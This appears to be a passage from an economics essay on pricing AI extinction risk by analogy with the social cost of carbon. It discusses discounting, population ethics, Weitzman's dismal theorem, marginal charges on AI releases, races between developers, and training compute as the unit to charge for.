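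Officially, the figure returned to zero because the estimates are too uncertain. They are very uncertain, but that doesn't make zero the best estimate. When Rennert and colleagues ran GIVE at a 3 percent discount rate, 95 percent of the results were above $12 a tonne. The runs leave out some kinds of uncertainty, so the true value could be lower or much higher. Someone who cares only about Americans and discounts at 7 percent can defend a value of $1. Defending zero would require evidence that the harms and benefits of warming cancel out, and EPA offered none in its analysis of the vehicle repeal.

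## Where does human extinction appear in these models?

None of the official US values, from $1 to $190, included a cost for human extinction. Standard climate models leave extinction out of the damages and include it, if at all, in the discount rate, where it makes future harm count for less.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

Human extinction appears most clearly in the Stern Review, where the time preference of 0.1 percent is the yearly chance that some disaster unrelated to climate policy ends humanity. At that rate, humanity has about a 90.5 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. A loss a century from now counts for about 90.5 percent of its size because there may be nobody left to suffer it.

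A greater danger of extinction lowers the social cost of carbon (SCC). The invented tonne emitted in 2030, which does damage in 2050, 2100 and 2200, had an SCC of $101 at a discount rate of 2 percent. If an economist becomes convinced that AI adds a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, humanity's chance of reaching those three dates falls to 82, 49 and 18 percent, and the SCC falls to $47. The arithmetic is right, since a tonne can't harm people who never exist. But a government that looked only at the SCC would conclude that it could worry less about the future, even though the world had become far more dangerous.

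Some modellers treat time preference as an extinction hazard, the yearly probability that humanity ends. Nordhaus and EPA instead matched their discount rates to market returns, so even their discounting doesn't explicitly include extinction. If Nordhaus's 1.5 percent rate of time preference were an extinction hazard, humanity would have only a 22 percent chance of surviving the century.

Nordhaus remarked in his critique of the Review that growth theory had largely left uncertain extinction unexplored. A few economists had studied it. In 1976 Maureen Cropper modelled a pollution disaster that permanently ended society's welfare, and later work on climate catastrophes built on hers. But little of this work influenced the official carbon price. *The focus on emissions*, an essay on utilitarianism and climate change, criticizes SCC estimates for ignoring the small chance that warming destroys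 civilization or the human species. The criticism is fair about extinction. PAGE's "discontinuity" is a kind of catastrophe, but it only makes people poorer.

### A population that no policy can change

Most cost-benefit climate models measure welfare like this:

W = Σₜ e^(−ρt) · Lₜ · u(cₜ)

Lₜ is the number of people alive in year t, and u(cₜ) is the utility, or well-being, of a person who consumes cₜ. The model multiplies the two, discounts the result and adds up the years. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, found that all the leading models of this type used such a sum and took their population from an outside projection. A carbon tax in these models can therefore change how rich the people of 2150 are, but not how many of them there are. Bressler's model is an exception because it subtracts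 the people killed by heat.

A model with a fixed population can't represent extinction within a run. The closest a modeller can get is to destroy all output, which leaves billions of people with nothing to consume. Many common utility functions treat this as infinitely bad, so it outweighs everything else in the calculation. Extinction can also enter as a discount on future harms, which lowers the estimated social cost of carbon, but this doesn't represent a world without people either.

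The population forecast still affects the carbon price a great deal. Scovronick and colleagues compared two United Nations projections that assume half a child more or half a child fewer per woman than the central forecast. In DICE, the higher projection raised the SCC in 2025 by 85 percent, because more people would suffer from the same warming. The effect on climate policy was about as large as lowering time preference from 1.5 to 0.1 percent, which is roughly the gap between Nordhaus and Stern. Economists have debated time preference for decades but have hardly debated the population forecast.

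### The utility constant

Adding the same number, k, to everyone's utility in every year doesn't change the SCC. It changes total welfare by k · Σₜ e^(−ρt) · Lₜ, but nothing in that sum depends on emissions, so the change cancels when the modeller subtracts the run with the extra tonne from the run without it. The value of an extra dollar also stays the same, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope of the utility curve.

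This number, the utility constant, fixes how good being alive is compared with not existing. A simple utility function shows how much depends on it:

u(c) = k − 1/c

The function has an elasticity of marginal utility of 2, the value Nordhaus used in 2007. If today's consumption is set to c = 1, a year of life has a utility of k − 1. Marginal utility is 1/c², which equals 1 at today's consumption, so one unit of utility is worth one year of today's consumption. The last column below shows the undiscounted change in welfare per person, in a constant population, if extinction comes a century early.

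| Utility constant | Utility of a year of life | Effect of losing 1 percent of a year's consumption | Effect of extinction a century early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.01 | +100 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | −0.01 | −450 |

With a constant of zero, every year that anyone lives scores −1, so extinction counts as a gain. An economist can use this function to price carbon without believing that, because the SCC depends only on the third column, which is the same in every row.

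The constant k = 5.5 comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL). Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, divides a VSL of $10 million by yearly US consumption of $56,000 per person, which makes the rest of an average American's life worth about 180 years of consumption. The average American is about 40 and has another 40 years to live, so without discounting, each remaining year is worth 4.5 years of consumption, and k has to be 5.5. Discounting at 1 percent a year, as Jones does, would raise the 4.5 to about 5.4.

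Valuing a year of life at 4.5 years of consumption means that a person would give up about 0.45 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a year of life. It doesn't mean that anyone could pay 4.5 years of consumption for one year of life.

Fitting the constant to American choices gives implausible results for poorer people. At 5.5, utility falls to zero when consumption is 18 percent of the US level, or about $10,000 a year. World consumption averaged just under $12,000 per person in 2020, so the function assigns negative utility to billions of living people, which is plainly wrong. A logarithmic utility function can match the same VSL with a zero point of only about $620. Both functions give the same value for a year of an American's life but could rank a poor future differently relative to no future, so a VSL from one rich country can't settle which ranking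 is right.

DICE's utility function also has an implicit zero point, which Scovronick and colleagues calculate in an appendix as a GDP per person of $3,775 a year. When they tried other values, the carbon taxes stayed exactly the same, but the comparison of welfare between population projections changed greatly. The future with low population growth had 71 percent as much welfare as the central projection when the zero point was about $730, and 40 percent when it was $3,775.

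With the threshold for a life that improves the world set at an income of $10,000, total welfare was negative in all three projections, because the poorer decades at the start outweighed the richer ones later. Taken literally, this means it would have been better for humanity to end in 2010, when the model run begins. Scovronick and colleagues think $10,000 is too high, since it implies that adding people with the income of an average Moroccan or Ukrainian makes the world worse. But a planner who accepted that threshold would still recommend the same carbon tax as everyone else, so decades of work on the SCC have not tested the number that matters most for extinction.

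### When policy can change the hazard

To price a reduction in extinction risk, a modeller has to let policy change the hazard. Let h be the probability that humanity ends at the close of this year. Then:

W = v₀ + (1 − h) · V

Here v₀ is this year's welfare, and V is the expected welfare after that if humanity survives the year. If a policy lowers the hazard h by a small amount Δ and changes nothing else, W rises by Δ · V. Dividing this gain by the marginal utility of a dollar today converts it into money, as in the SCC formula.

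The SCC depends only on the slope of the utility curve, because it measures how much a little more consumption would help people who exist in any case. V depends on the height of the curve, which shifts with the constant. If the constant is zero, V is negative and the formula implies that more risk is better.

Suppose population and consumption stay at today's levels, the constant is 5.5, the hazard after this year is 0.1 percent a year, and there is no other reason to discount. Humanity can then expect to survive another 1,000 years, and V is 4,500 years of consumption for each person alive. Lowering this year's hazard by 1 in 10,000 is worth 0.45 years of the world's consumption.

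If the later hazard is 1 percent instead, humanity can expect only 100 more years, and the same cut is worth a tenth as much. A higher risk of extinction in later years makes reducing the risk this year less valuable, just as it lowers the SCC. Economic growth has little effect on V with this utility function, because utility can never exceed 5.5 however rich people become. V therefore depends almost entirely on how many people live and for how long.

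A lasting reduction in extinction risk is worth far more than a temporary one. If a policy permanently lowers the annual risk from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, humanity's expected future grows from 1,000 to 1,111 years. The extra 111 years are worth 500 years of consumption, more than 1,000 times the value of the one-year cut. A rule that delays a dangerous AI system for a year could therefore be worth a tiny fraction of one that makes all later systems safer, even if both lower this year's risk by the same amount.

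### Which people count?

So far V has included everyone who would ever live, and people disagree about whether it should. On the total view, any extra life with positive utility makes the world better. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if its utility is above some threshold, which can be higher than the level at which life is worth living for the person living it. Others count only people who will exist anyway. On their view, extinction now would kill everyone alive but would not wrong the people who were never born, because there are no such people.

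The table shows the value of avoiding extinction now under these views, using the example above. Values are in years of today's consumption for each person alive. About 40 of the 1,000 expected years belong to people living today, and the rest to people born later.

| View | People alive now | Later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who will exist anyway | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Total view | 180 | 4,320 | 4,500 |
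| Critical level at half of today's consumption | 180 | 960 | 1,140 |
| Critical level at 125 percent of today's consumption | 180 | −192 | −12 |

In the critical-level rows, each later year of life counts as u(c) minus the utility at the threshold. The utility constant cancels, and the threshold takes over its role. In the last row, the threshold is above everyone's consumption, so extinction counts as slightly better than survival. But if consumption grew by 2 percent a year, people would pass the threshold in about 11 years and survival would be valuable again.

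Extinction is a large loss even on the narrowest view, which counts only people alive today. The 180 years in the first row are the VSL of those people, and Jones uses the same count as a baseline before adding a separate term for future generations. In a cautious version, the later population is as large as today's and each newborn has twice as much life ahead as the average living person, which triples the value to 540 years. On the total view, the value is 25 times the baseline. Population ethics therefore has a large effect on the size of the price, but it determines whether there should be a price at all only for someone who sets a very high critical level.

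The average view is harder to classify, because there are several ways to average well-being over time. Scovronick and colleagues average it within each period and then add up the averages. On this version, extinction is bad because it removes whole periods of good lives, but it is equally bad whether those periods would have held one billion people or ten billion.

Another version divides the total well-being of everyone who ever lives by the number of people who ever live. Extinction then matters mainly if the people it prevents from existing would have been better or worse off than the average. Taken strictly, that average includes the dead. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Scovronick and colleagues quote, objected that the case for having a child today would then depend partly on how well people lived in the Stone Age. This strong objection applies equally to the case for preventing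 extinction.

*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as writing that the choice among total well-being, average well-being and "something else" will make "a great difference to the conclusions we reach". Scovronick and colleagues found that a larger population raised the SCC by 85 percent on the total view but only 5 percent on the average view. Slower population growth, modeled as a move from the central projection to the low one, raised welfare by 0.6 percent on the average view and cut it by about 60 percent on the total view.

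Critical levels, by contrast, have no effect on the SCC when the population is fixed. The view that counts only people who will exist anyway would, if applied strictly, remove most of the distant damage from the SCC. *The focus on emissions* points out that a carbon tax changes how much people travel, whom they meet and whom they have children with. After a few generations, the people alive with the tax would be different individuals from the people alive without it. The view seems to have no effect in the models because they treat everyone in the projection as certain to exist.

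A government that uses the SCC has therefore rejected the strictest version of that view, since it counts harm to whoever is alive in 2150. That doesn't mean it has accepted the total view, because a government can care how well future people live without caring how many of them there are. The carbon precedent supports including later generations when an AI system would make them poorer or sicker, but it doesn't establish how much is lost if they never exist.

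### Climate models with an extinction hazard

A few economists have put extinction into a climate model as something that policy can prevent. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, started with Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent a year and let it rise with temperature:

hazard = 0.001 + b · (warming − 1 °C)

The parameter b is the extra yearly chance of extinction for each degree of warming above 1 °C. The model includes no other time preference, so it discounts welfare only for the risk of extinction, which policy can change. Lowering that risk makes later generations more likely to exist and gives more weight to any climate damage they would suffer.

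Méjean and colleagues compared emissions continuing on past trends with a policy that holds warming to 3 °C. In one test they removed all ordinary climate damage, so that cutting emissions only made people poorer. Continuing on past trends ranked higher under the total view when b was zero, but the 3 °C policy ranked higher when b was just 1 in 10 million, the smallest positive value they tried.

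The example that values a year of life at 4.5 years of consumption shows roughly why so small a risk could change the decision. Two degrees less warming would lower the annual hazard by 1 in 5 million, which would lengthen humanity's expected future from 1,000 years by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. That gain is worth 0.9 years of the world's consumption, enough to justify spending close to 1 percent of consumption for a century. The result depends heavily on treating all generations equally, because adding Nordhaus's time preference of 1.5 percent to the hazard shrinks the same benefit to little more than a day's consumption.

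It also depends on looking very far ahead. Méjean and colleagues had to run the calculation for 10,000 years to include nearly all of humanity's expected future, and they warn that a shorter horizon can wrongly favour doing nothing. EPA's calculation stops in 2300, but at Stern's hazard rate, about three-quarters of the expected future comes after that date.

When they included climate damage and added a stricter 2 °C policy, the preferred policy depended on population ethics. With an inequality aversion (their name for the elasticity of marginal utility) of 1.5, 2 °C ranked above 3 °C under the total view once b reached 1 in 10 million. Under the average view, it did so only once b reached 1 in 100,000, a hazard 100 times as large. Above that level, 2 °C was the preferred policy under both views and all the mixtures between them.

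In a 2019 conference paper, *When opposites attract*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues compared 250 carbon budgets to find the best one. A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that the world may emit after 2015. For a view halfway between total and average, with an inequality aversion of 2.5, raising b from zero to 1 in 10 million lowered the best budget from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes. When b was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the smallest budget, 400 billion tonnes, was best under every ethical view they tried.

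At a risk of 1 in 10, the best policy loosened again. This is a "doom effect", in which future generations are so unlikely to exist that the model's best policy is higher consumption now. The same reasoning lowered the SCC from $101 to $47, but here policy can partly control the hazard, and the best policy loosens for this reason only when the hazard is extreme.

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues also complicate Dasgupta's argument that more concern for equality means doing less for a richer future. In *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (2020), they explain that higher inequality aversion can lower both the welfare cost of cutting today's consumption and the welfare gain from preventing extinction. Which effect is larger depends on the case. In the 2019 paper, unless the planner held the pure average view, both low and high inequality aversion could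 favour tight carbon budgets, while intermediate levels favoured looser ones.

These models show that the carbon method can include extinction once policy can change the hazard, but they don't show how large the hazard is. Méjean and colleagues describe their numbers as "illustrative and tentative", and say that there is little, if any, evidence even for Stern's 0.1 percent. They set the upper limit of b by reasoning that nobody can be certain humanity would die out if warming went 10 °C beyond the first degree. They set the lower limit four orders of magnitude below Stern's figure, which makes the highest value a million times the lowest.

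## Why does a marginal price fail for a total loss?

Even if everyone agreed on the yearly chance of extinction, the carbon method would pose another problem, because the social cost of carbon (SCC) is a marginal price. It is the value of the harm from one more tonne in a world where incomes are practically the same with or without that tonne. Multiplying $190 by the 8,300 million tonnes from EPA's repeal of the vehicle standards is reasonable, because even that many tonnes warm the planet by only about 0.004 °C. It would be unreasonable to apply the same price to all the carbon dioxide that people will emit this century, because removing that much would change how rich and how warm the world is, and the harm from each tonne depends on both.

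### Changes too large for their price

Economists call a change non-marginal if it is large enough to alter the incomes and prices used to value it. Conventional benefit-cost analysis multiplies each gain or loss by the value of one extra dollar. Dietz and Hepburn (2013) explain in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* that this works for small changes because the utility curve is nearly straight over them. Over a large loss the curve bends, so each further dollar lost reduces utility by more than the last.

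Suppose a person loses part of one year's consumption. The second column of the table prices every lost dollar the same as the first. In the other columns, the value of a dollar rises as the person gets poorer, for two values of η, the elasticity of marginal utility. All losses are in years of normal consumption.

| Share of consumption lost | Marginal price | True loss, η = 1 | True loss, η = 2 |
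|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 100% | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The marginal method slightly understates the harm from a 10 percent loss, but when η is 2, it counts only a hundredth of the harm from a 99 percent loss.

Dietz and Hepburn tested the error on real proposals. They used DICE to value a programme that holds carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million for 200 years, once with the marginal method, which applies ordinary discounting along a fixed path of incomes, and once by comparing total welfare with and without the programme. With a time preference of 1 percent and η at 0.5, the marginal method missed $25 trillion, or about 30 percent of the programme's value. With η at 1, it showed a net loss on two of the three income paths, although the programme raised welfare. The true gain was small,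 so this sign error matters less than it sounds. The same problem can affect a single dam in a small country. The Nam Theun II dam cost Laos about a tenth of its national consumption, and for some high values of η the marginal method again got the sign wrong.

Most SCC estimates have shared this weakness to some degree. Of the 103 estimates in an earlier review by Tol, 62 used a discount rate fixed in advance, regardless of how much climate damage slowed growth. Weitzman had also warned in his review of Stern's work that a small chance of a collapse in growth falls outside marginal analysis.

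### What people would pay and what they would accept

The value of a statistical life (VSL) has the same fault, which appears at levels of risk that people seriously discuss for AI. Jones multiplies a VSL of $10 million by a 1 percent risk of death and gets a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person of about $85,000. He points out that the first figure reflects the value of a whole remaining life and the second is only one year's income, so people could spread the payment over 10 or 20 years.

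Spreading the payment makes it affordable to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, but not a much larger one. An average American with 40 years left, consuming $56,000 a year, will consume about $2.2 million. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 23 percent risk of death would cost more than that, and avoiding certain death would cost over four times as much. The $10 million is the slope, at tiny risks, of a curve showing how much people would pay to avoid risks of different sizes, and the curve soon bends as the risk grows.

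Which way it bends depends on the question. Economists can ask how much a person would pay to remove a risk, or how much that person would have to receive to accept it. A utility function from Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how far the answers can diverge. If η is 2 and a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the function is:

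u(c) = 101 − 1/c

Here c is this year's consumption relative to normal, so living at normal consumption (c = 1) scores 100, and death scores zero. The most a person would pay to remove a probability q of death is 100q ÷ (1 + 100q) of a year's consumption. The table compares this with the straight-line price, 100q, and with the smallest payment the person would accept to bear the risk.

| Risk of death | Straight-line price | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
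|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 1 in 200 | 50% | 33% | 101% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 50% | no sum is enough |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000% | 91% | no sum is enough |
| Certain death | 10,000% | 99% | no sum is enough |

The payments in the third column come out of a single year's consumption. Borrowing would raise them, but never above what the person owns and will earn, whereas the compensation a person would need for accepting a risk has no such limit. In this example, no sum is enough once the risk reaches about 1 percent, because even unlimited wealth raises utility only from 100 to 101, which doesn't make up for a 1 percent chance of losing everything. With logarithmic utility, some sum is enough for any risk short of certain death, but for a risk of 1 in 10 it is about 67,000 years of consumption.

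EPA's estimates value a risk at what people would pay to avoid it. People whom an AI company endangers without asking could reasonably object that they shouldn't have to buy their safety, and that the company should owe them what they would accept to bear the risk. For a tonne of carbon dioxide, the two measures barely differ because the added risk to each person is so small. For a 1 percent risk of extinction, the first measure gives half a year's consumption, while the second gives no price. The company would also have to pay any compensation before the disaster, and it can't pay people who are not yet born.

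### The dismal theorem

Weitzman introduced this utility function to keep a different calculation from giving an infinite result. His argument, which he called the dismal theorem, begins with a multiplier that nobody knows precisely. For climate change, the multiplier is a broad version of climate sensitivity that includes feedbacks such as methane from thawing soils. Weitzman drew on 22 studies and a rough allowance for feedbacks, and assumed that doubling carbon dioxide has a 5 percent chance of eventually causing more than 10 °C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

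Limited data make extreme outcomes more likely than they seem. If economic growth follows a normal distribution and people know its spread, a result ten standard deviations below average has a chance of about 8 in a trillion trillion. If they have to estimate the spread from a few observations, they should use the Student-t distribution, which has a fatter tail. With ten degrees of freedom, meaning a small sample, the same result has a chance of about 8 in 10 million. More observations reduce that chance, but no finite number makes the tail thin, because disasters are the events people have observed least.

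With η at 2, the value of a dollar quadruples every time consumption halves. Economists calculate what a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is worth today by multiplying its value in each possible future by the probability of that future, then adding the results. The table gives an invented example with a 10 percent chance that consumption halves and smaller chances of further halvings.

| Future consumption | Value of a dollar | Added to the price if each further halving is a tenth as likely | Added to the price if each further halving is half as likely |
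|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 1/4 | $16 | $0.16 | $0.80 |
| 1/8 | $64 | $0.06 | $1.60 |
| 1/16 | $256 | $0.03 | $3.20 |
| 1/1,024 | $1,048,576 | $0.0001 | $205 |
| Sum of all halvings | | $0.67 | no limit |

In the last column, the severity of disasters grows faster than their probability falls, so the sum grows without limit. Weitzman's tail is even fatter. Far enough out, each further halving of consumption is almost as likely as the one before, while the value of a dollar still quadruples. The expected price is therefore infinite, and stays infinite for any positive risk aversion and any constant rate of time preference.

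To get a finite price, Weitzman set a floor on consumption, below which people die. The floor depends on the value of survival:

floor = 1 ÷ (1 + λ), when η is 2

λ is the value of survival in years of consumption per person. Ordinary VSL studies suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the floor at 1 percent of today's consumption. But Weitzman wanted λ to stand for the survival of civilization, or even of life on Earth, which he presumed to be worth much more. With a λ of 1,000, the floor falls to 0.1 percent.

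In the invented example, if each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, a guaranteed future dollar is worth about $1.55 with either floor. If each is half as likely, it is worth about $58 with the higher floor and $597 with the lower one. The price is finite, but it depends almost entirely on a value that nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman's example is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With a λ of 1,000, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. With a λ of 100, the same formula gives 33 percent.

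Weitzman thought the theorem might also apply to about half a dozen other dangers, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He worried less about asteroids than about climate change, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit Earth. He didn't discuss runaway computer systems further, but by the same reasoning they are more like climate change than asteroids, since nobody has a record of earlier cases.

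### Which premises the critics reject

In a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus objected to the claim that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. He imagined an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even when the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion, or far smaller. No society behaves like this, and a society that tried would spend everything on the first remote danger it identified. This is a convincing objection to an infinite price, but it doesn't establish how large a finite price should be.

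He also doubted that the tail is fat enough. He took ice-core records to suggest an upper limit on climate sensitivity of around 12 °C. In the worst falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found that the probability of a disaster dropped so quickly with its size that the price would stay finite unless η was at least 4. This evidence is weaker than the asteroid example. Each fall happened while the rest of the world continued to trade and send aid, so these countries' history can't show how likely a global collapse is.

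Nordhaus's remaining objection was that the theorem does not account for policy. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they may make the expected loss infinite without affecting what anyone should do. In the published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and that no universal rule determines when benefit-cost analysis applies.

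Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examined the critics' arguments and accepted only the one about utility. Some economists had pointed out that an infinite price for the first dollar sent to the future doesn't justify sending everything, because the price falls as soon as future people have a little more. Millner replied that this assumes people can send consumption to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions only makes disasters less likely, so the price can still be infinite.

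Others had argued that physics limits how warm the world can get by any given date, because a very sensitive climate takes much longer to heat up. Millner thought this plausible but insufficient. Standard damage functions leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead reaches zero at some temperature, and the world has any chance of getting there, the expected loss is infinite for any η of 1 or more, even without a fat tail.

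Millner did accept that the usual utility functions are wrong for catastrophes. Other functions stay finite as consumption approaches zero, which makes the tail much less important. But choosing among them is an ethical decision about how bad a catastrophe is, and surveys of what individuals would pay may not settle it. Even if every person's utility has a lower limit, society's total utility may not, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate it. Replying to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

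A model that fixes the utility constant avoids the dismal theorem's infinity by giving extinction a finite value. But the price still depends, as the theorem implies, on that value and on the probability of the worst case, and ordinary data cannot supply either.

### Two disasters at once

Analysts usually value each danger separately, but *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that large dangers can't be valued this way. In its example, two disasters are certain to happen. Each cuts future consumption in half, and preventing either one costs 35 percent of current and future consumption. With η at 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40 percent to prevent one disaster while still facing the other, so each project passes a benefit-cost test.

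| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing one disaster is better than preventing both. After paying for the first project, people are poorer now and less threatened later, so they would give up only 33 percent of what they have left to prevent the second disaster, and doing so costs 35 percent. They would give up 60 percent to prevent both, which is less than the 80 percent they would give up if the separate values could be added. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with three disasters, the best policy is to prevent the two lesser ones and accept the third, even though preventing it would bring the largest benefit.

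When disasters destroy consumption but leave people alive, the risk of a second disaster makes preventing the first more valuable, because the second would make survivors poorer. For extinction, the effect of other dangers can be the opposite. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have an independent 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Removing the AI risk raises humanity's chance of survival from 81 to 90 percent. If governments have already removed the pandemic risk, removing the AI risk raises it from 90 to 100 percent, which is worth more. Whether or not a disaster would leave survivors, the right price for AI risk depends on what governments are doing about other dangers.

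### Pricing a small change in probability

Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary rule works for projects that are small compared with the economy, if there aren't too many of them. This saves part of the carbon method. Extinction is a total loss, but one company's decision to release one system may change its probability by very little. The expected loss of welfare is exactly proportional to that probability, however large the loss itself is:

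charge = increase in the probability of extinction × value of the loss

Converting the loss into money is also safe, provided the increase in risk is tiny. For a risk of 1 in a million, the amount people would pay to avoid it and the amount they would accept to bear it differ by only about 0.02 percent. A marginal charge can therefore work for a tiny increase in the risk of a total loss.

Suppose a government values the loss from extinction at 100 years of the world's current consumption, or about $10 quadrillion. The charge for a release that raises the probability of extinction by 1 in a billion would then be $10 million, which a large company could pay. At 1 in a million, the charge would be $10 billion, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual consumption. No company could pay that, and the calculation is no longer marginal.

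The value assigned to the loss has to be finite. If it were infinite, a developer would owe the same infinite charge for a careful release as for a reckless one, so the charge would give no one a reason to choose the safer system. Anyone whose activity had even the slightest chance of contributing to extinction would owe the same amount.

Small risks can also add up to a large one. If companies make 10,000 releases and each adds a risk of 1 in a million, the total risk is about 1 percent. With Weitzman's utility function and a λ of 100, the prices of the separate releases add up to a full year of consumption, but people would pay only half a year's consumption to remove the whole risk at once. A regulator would need to recalculate the price as the risks accumulated, much as analysts give later tonnes of carbon dioxide a higher SCC than earlier ones.

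### Thresholds and races

The charge also requires someone to work out how much one decision changes the probability of a total loss. For carbon, it doesn't matter who emits the extra tonne, and a company that cuts its emissions rarely causes a rival to emit the same amount. For AI, the risk may depend on who builds a system, and if one company holds back, a rival may build it instead.

Suppose the risk of extinction is zero while fewer than ten companies run a certain kind of system, and 1 percent once ten or more do. If exactly ten companies run it, any one of them could remove the whole risk by stopping, so under a marginal charge each pays for the full expected harm, and together they pay ten times that amount. If eleven run it, no company can change the risk by stopping alone, so the marginal charge is zero for everyone, although the risk is still 1 percent. A limit on the number of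 companies would work better than a price in this case.

A marginal price can work if the threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to 20 companies, each new company raises the chance of crossing it by 1 in 20, and the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. The charges on 20 companies then cover the whole 1 percent risk. Modellers treat climate tipping points in a similar way when they average over thousands of runs with different thresholds. This works only if the uncertainty is wide, because if most of the probability is concentrated near one number, the charge jumps when the number of companies gets close to it.

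Races cause a different problem, because the with-and-without comparison depends on what a rival would have done. Suppose whichever of two companies releases first takes the market and the other gives up. The careful company's system has a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, and the careless company's has a 3 in a million chance. If the careful company holds back, the careless one releases. By this comparison, the careful company's release lowers the risk by 2 in a million, so the government would owe it a subsidy for releasing a dangerous system. If both systems had a 2 in a million chance, neither company would owe anything for releasing, because its rival would have released instead.

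A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with no release. The careful company would then owe a third of what the careless one owed, and both would have a reason to make their systems safer. This rule is better when the charge covers every serious competitor, because it changes all their decisions together. But if the careless company is in a country that doesn't charge, the rule may stop the careful release and leave the careless one. The rule also misses any risk that a company creates by hurrying its rivals. If one company's announcement leads another to skip three months of safety tests, the first company pays nothing for the added danger, because it is in the second company's system.

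## Does AI risk have an equivalent of climate sensitivity?

To charge an AI company for a release, a regulator needs to know how much the release raises the probability of extinction. Economists who price carbon similarly need to know how much an extra tonne warms the planet. That depends largely on climate sensitivity, which climate scientists have spent decades estimating.

### What climate sensitivity does for carbon

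Each doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by roughly the same amount, the climate sensitivity, so:

warming = S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide and C₀ is its pre-industrial level, about 280 parts per million. At 420 parts per million, the planet eventually warms by 1.8 °C if S is 3 °C and by 2.3 °C if S is 4 °C. A climate model such as FaIR also calculates how fast the warming arrives and how much of each tonne stays in the air, but S sets the scale of the warming. If damage grows with the square of warming, the harm from one more tonne grows roughly with the square of S. Raising S from 2.5 to 4 °C then multiplies the social cost of carbon by about 2.6.

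In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of climate sensitivity of 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. In 1979 a US panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney had estimated 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and researchers hardly narrowed that range for the next four decades. Some researchers still dispute the newer range, including the climatologist James Hansen and his colleagues, who argue for about 4.5 °C.

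The range finally narrowed because separate kinds of evidence agreed. Physicists can calculate how much heat carbon dioxide traps, and satellites show how clouds and water vapour respond to warming. Thermometers and ocean measurements record how much the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century. Ice cores and sediments show how cold it was in the last ice age, when the air held about a third less carbon dioxide than it did just before industrialization.

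All of this evidence has weaknesses. Clouds are hard to model, air pollution has hidden some of the recent warming, and ice age temperatures have to be inferred from indirect evidence such as ice cores. But an error in modeling clouds doesn't affect the ice core evidence. If three independent methods were each typically off by 1 °C, their average would typically be off by about 0.6 °C.

Climate sensitivity anchors only the warming. Damage is much less certain, as the gap between GIVE and DSCIM on farm losses showed, so the carbon calculation has a fairly firm link followed by a loose one. The equivalent chain for AI is:

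added extinction risk per unit of activity = capability gained per unit × extinction risk added per gain in capability

### What would replace the tonne?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, which makes it a good unit to charge for. The most obvious equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers can measure it, and legislators already use it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

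But training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a training run. Many used far fewer, and some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier. California's threshold also counts later fine-tuning, so some of these models may still exceed it.

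One reason is that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as the research institute Epoch AI explains. If software efficiency tripled every year, a regulator would have to triple the charge per operation every year to keep the charge for a given capability constant. EPA's carbon price, by comparison, rises by about 1.6 percent a year.

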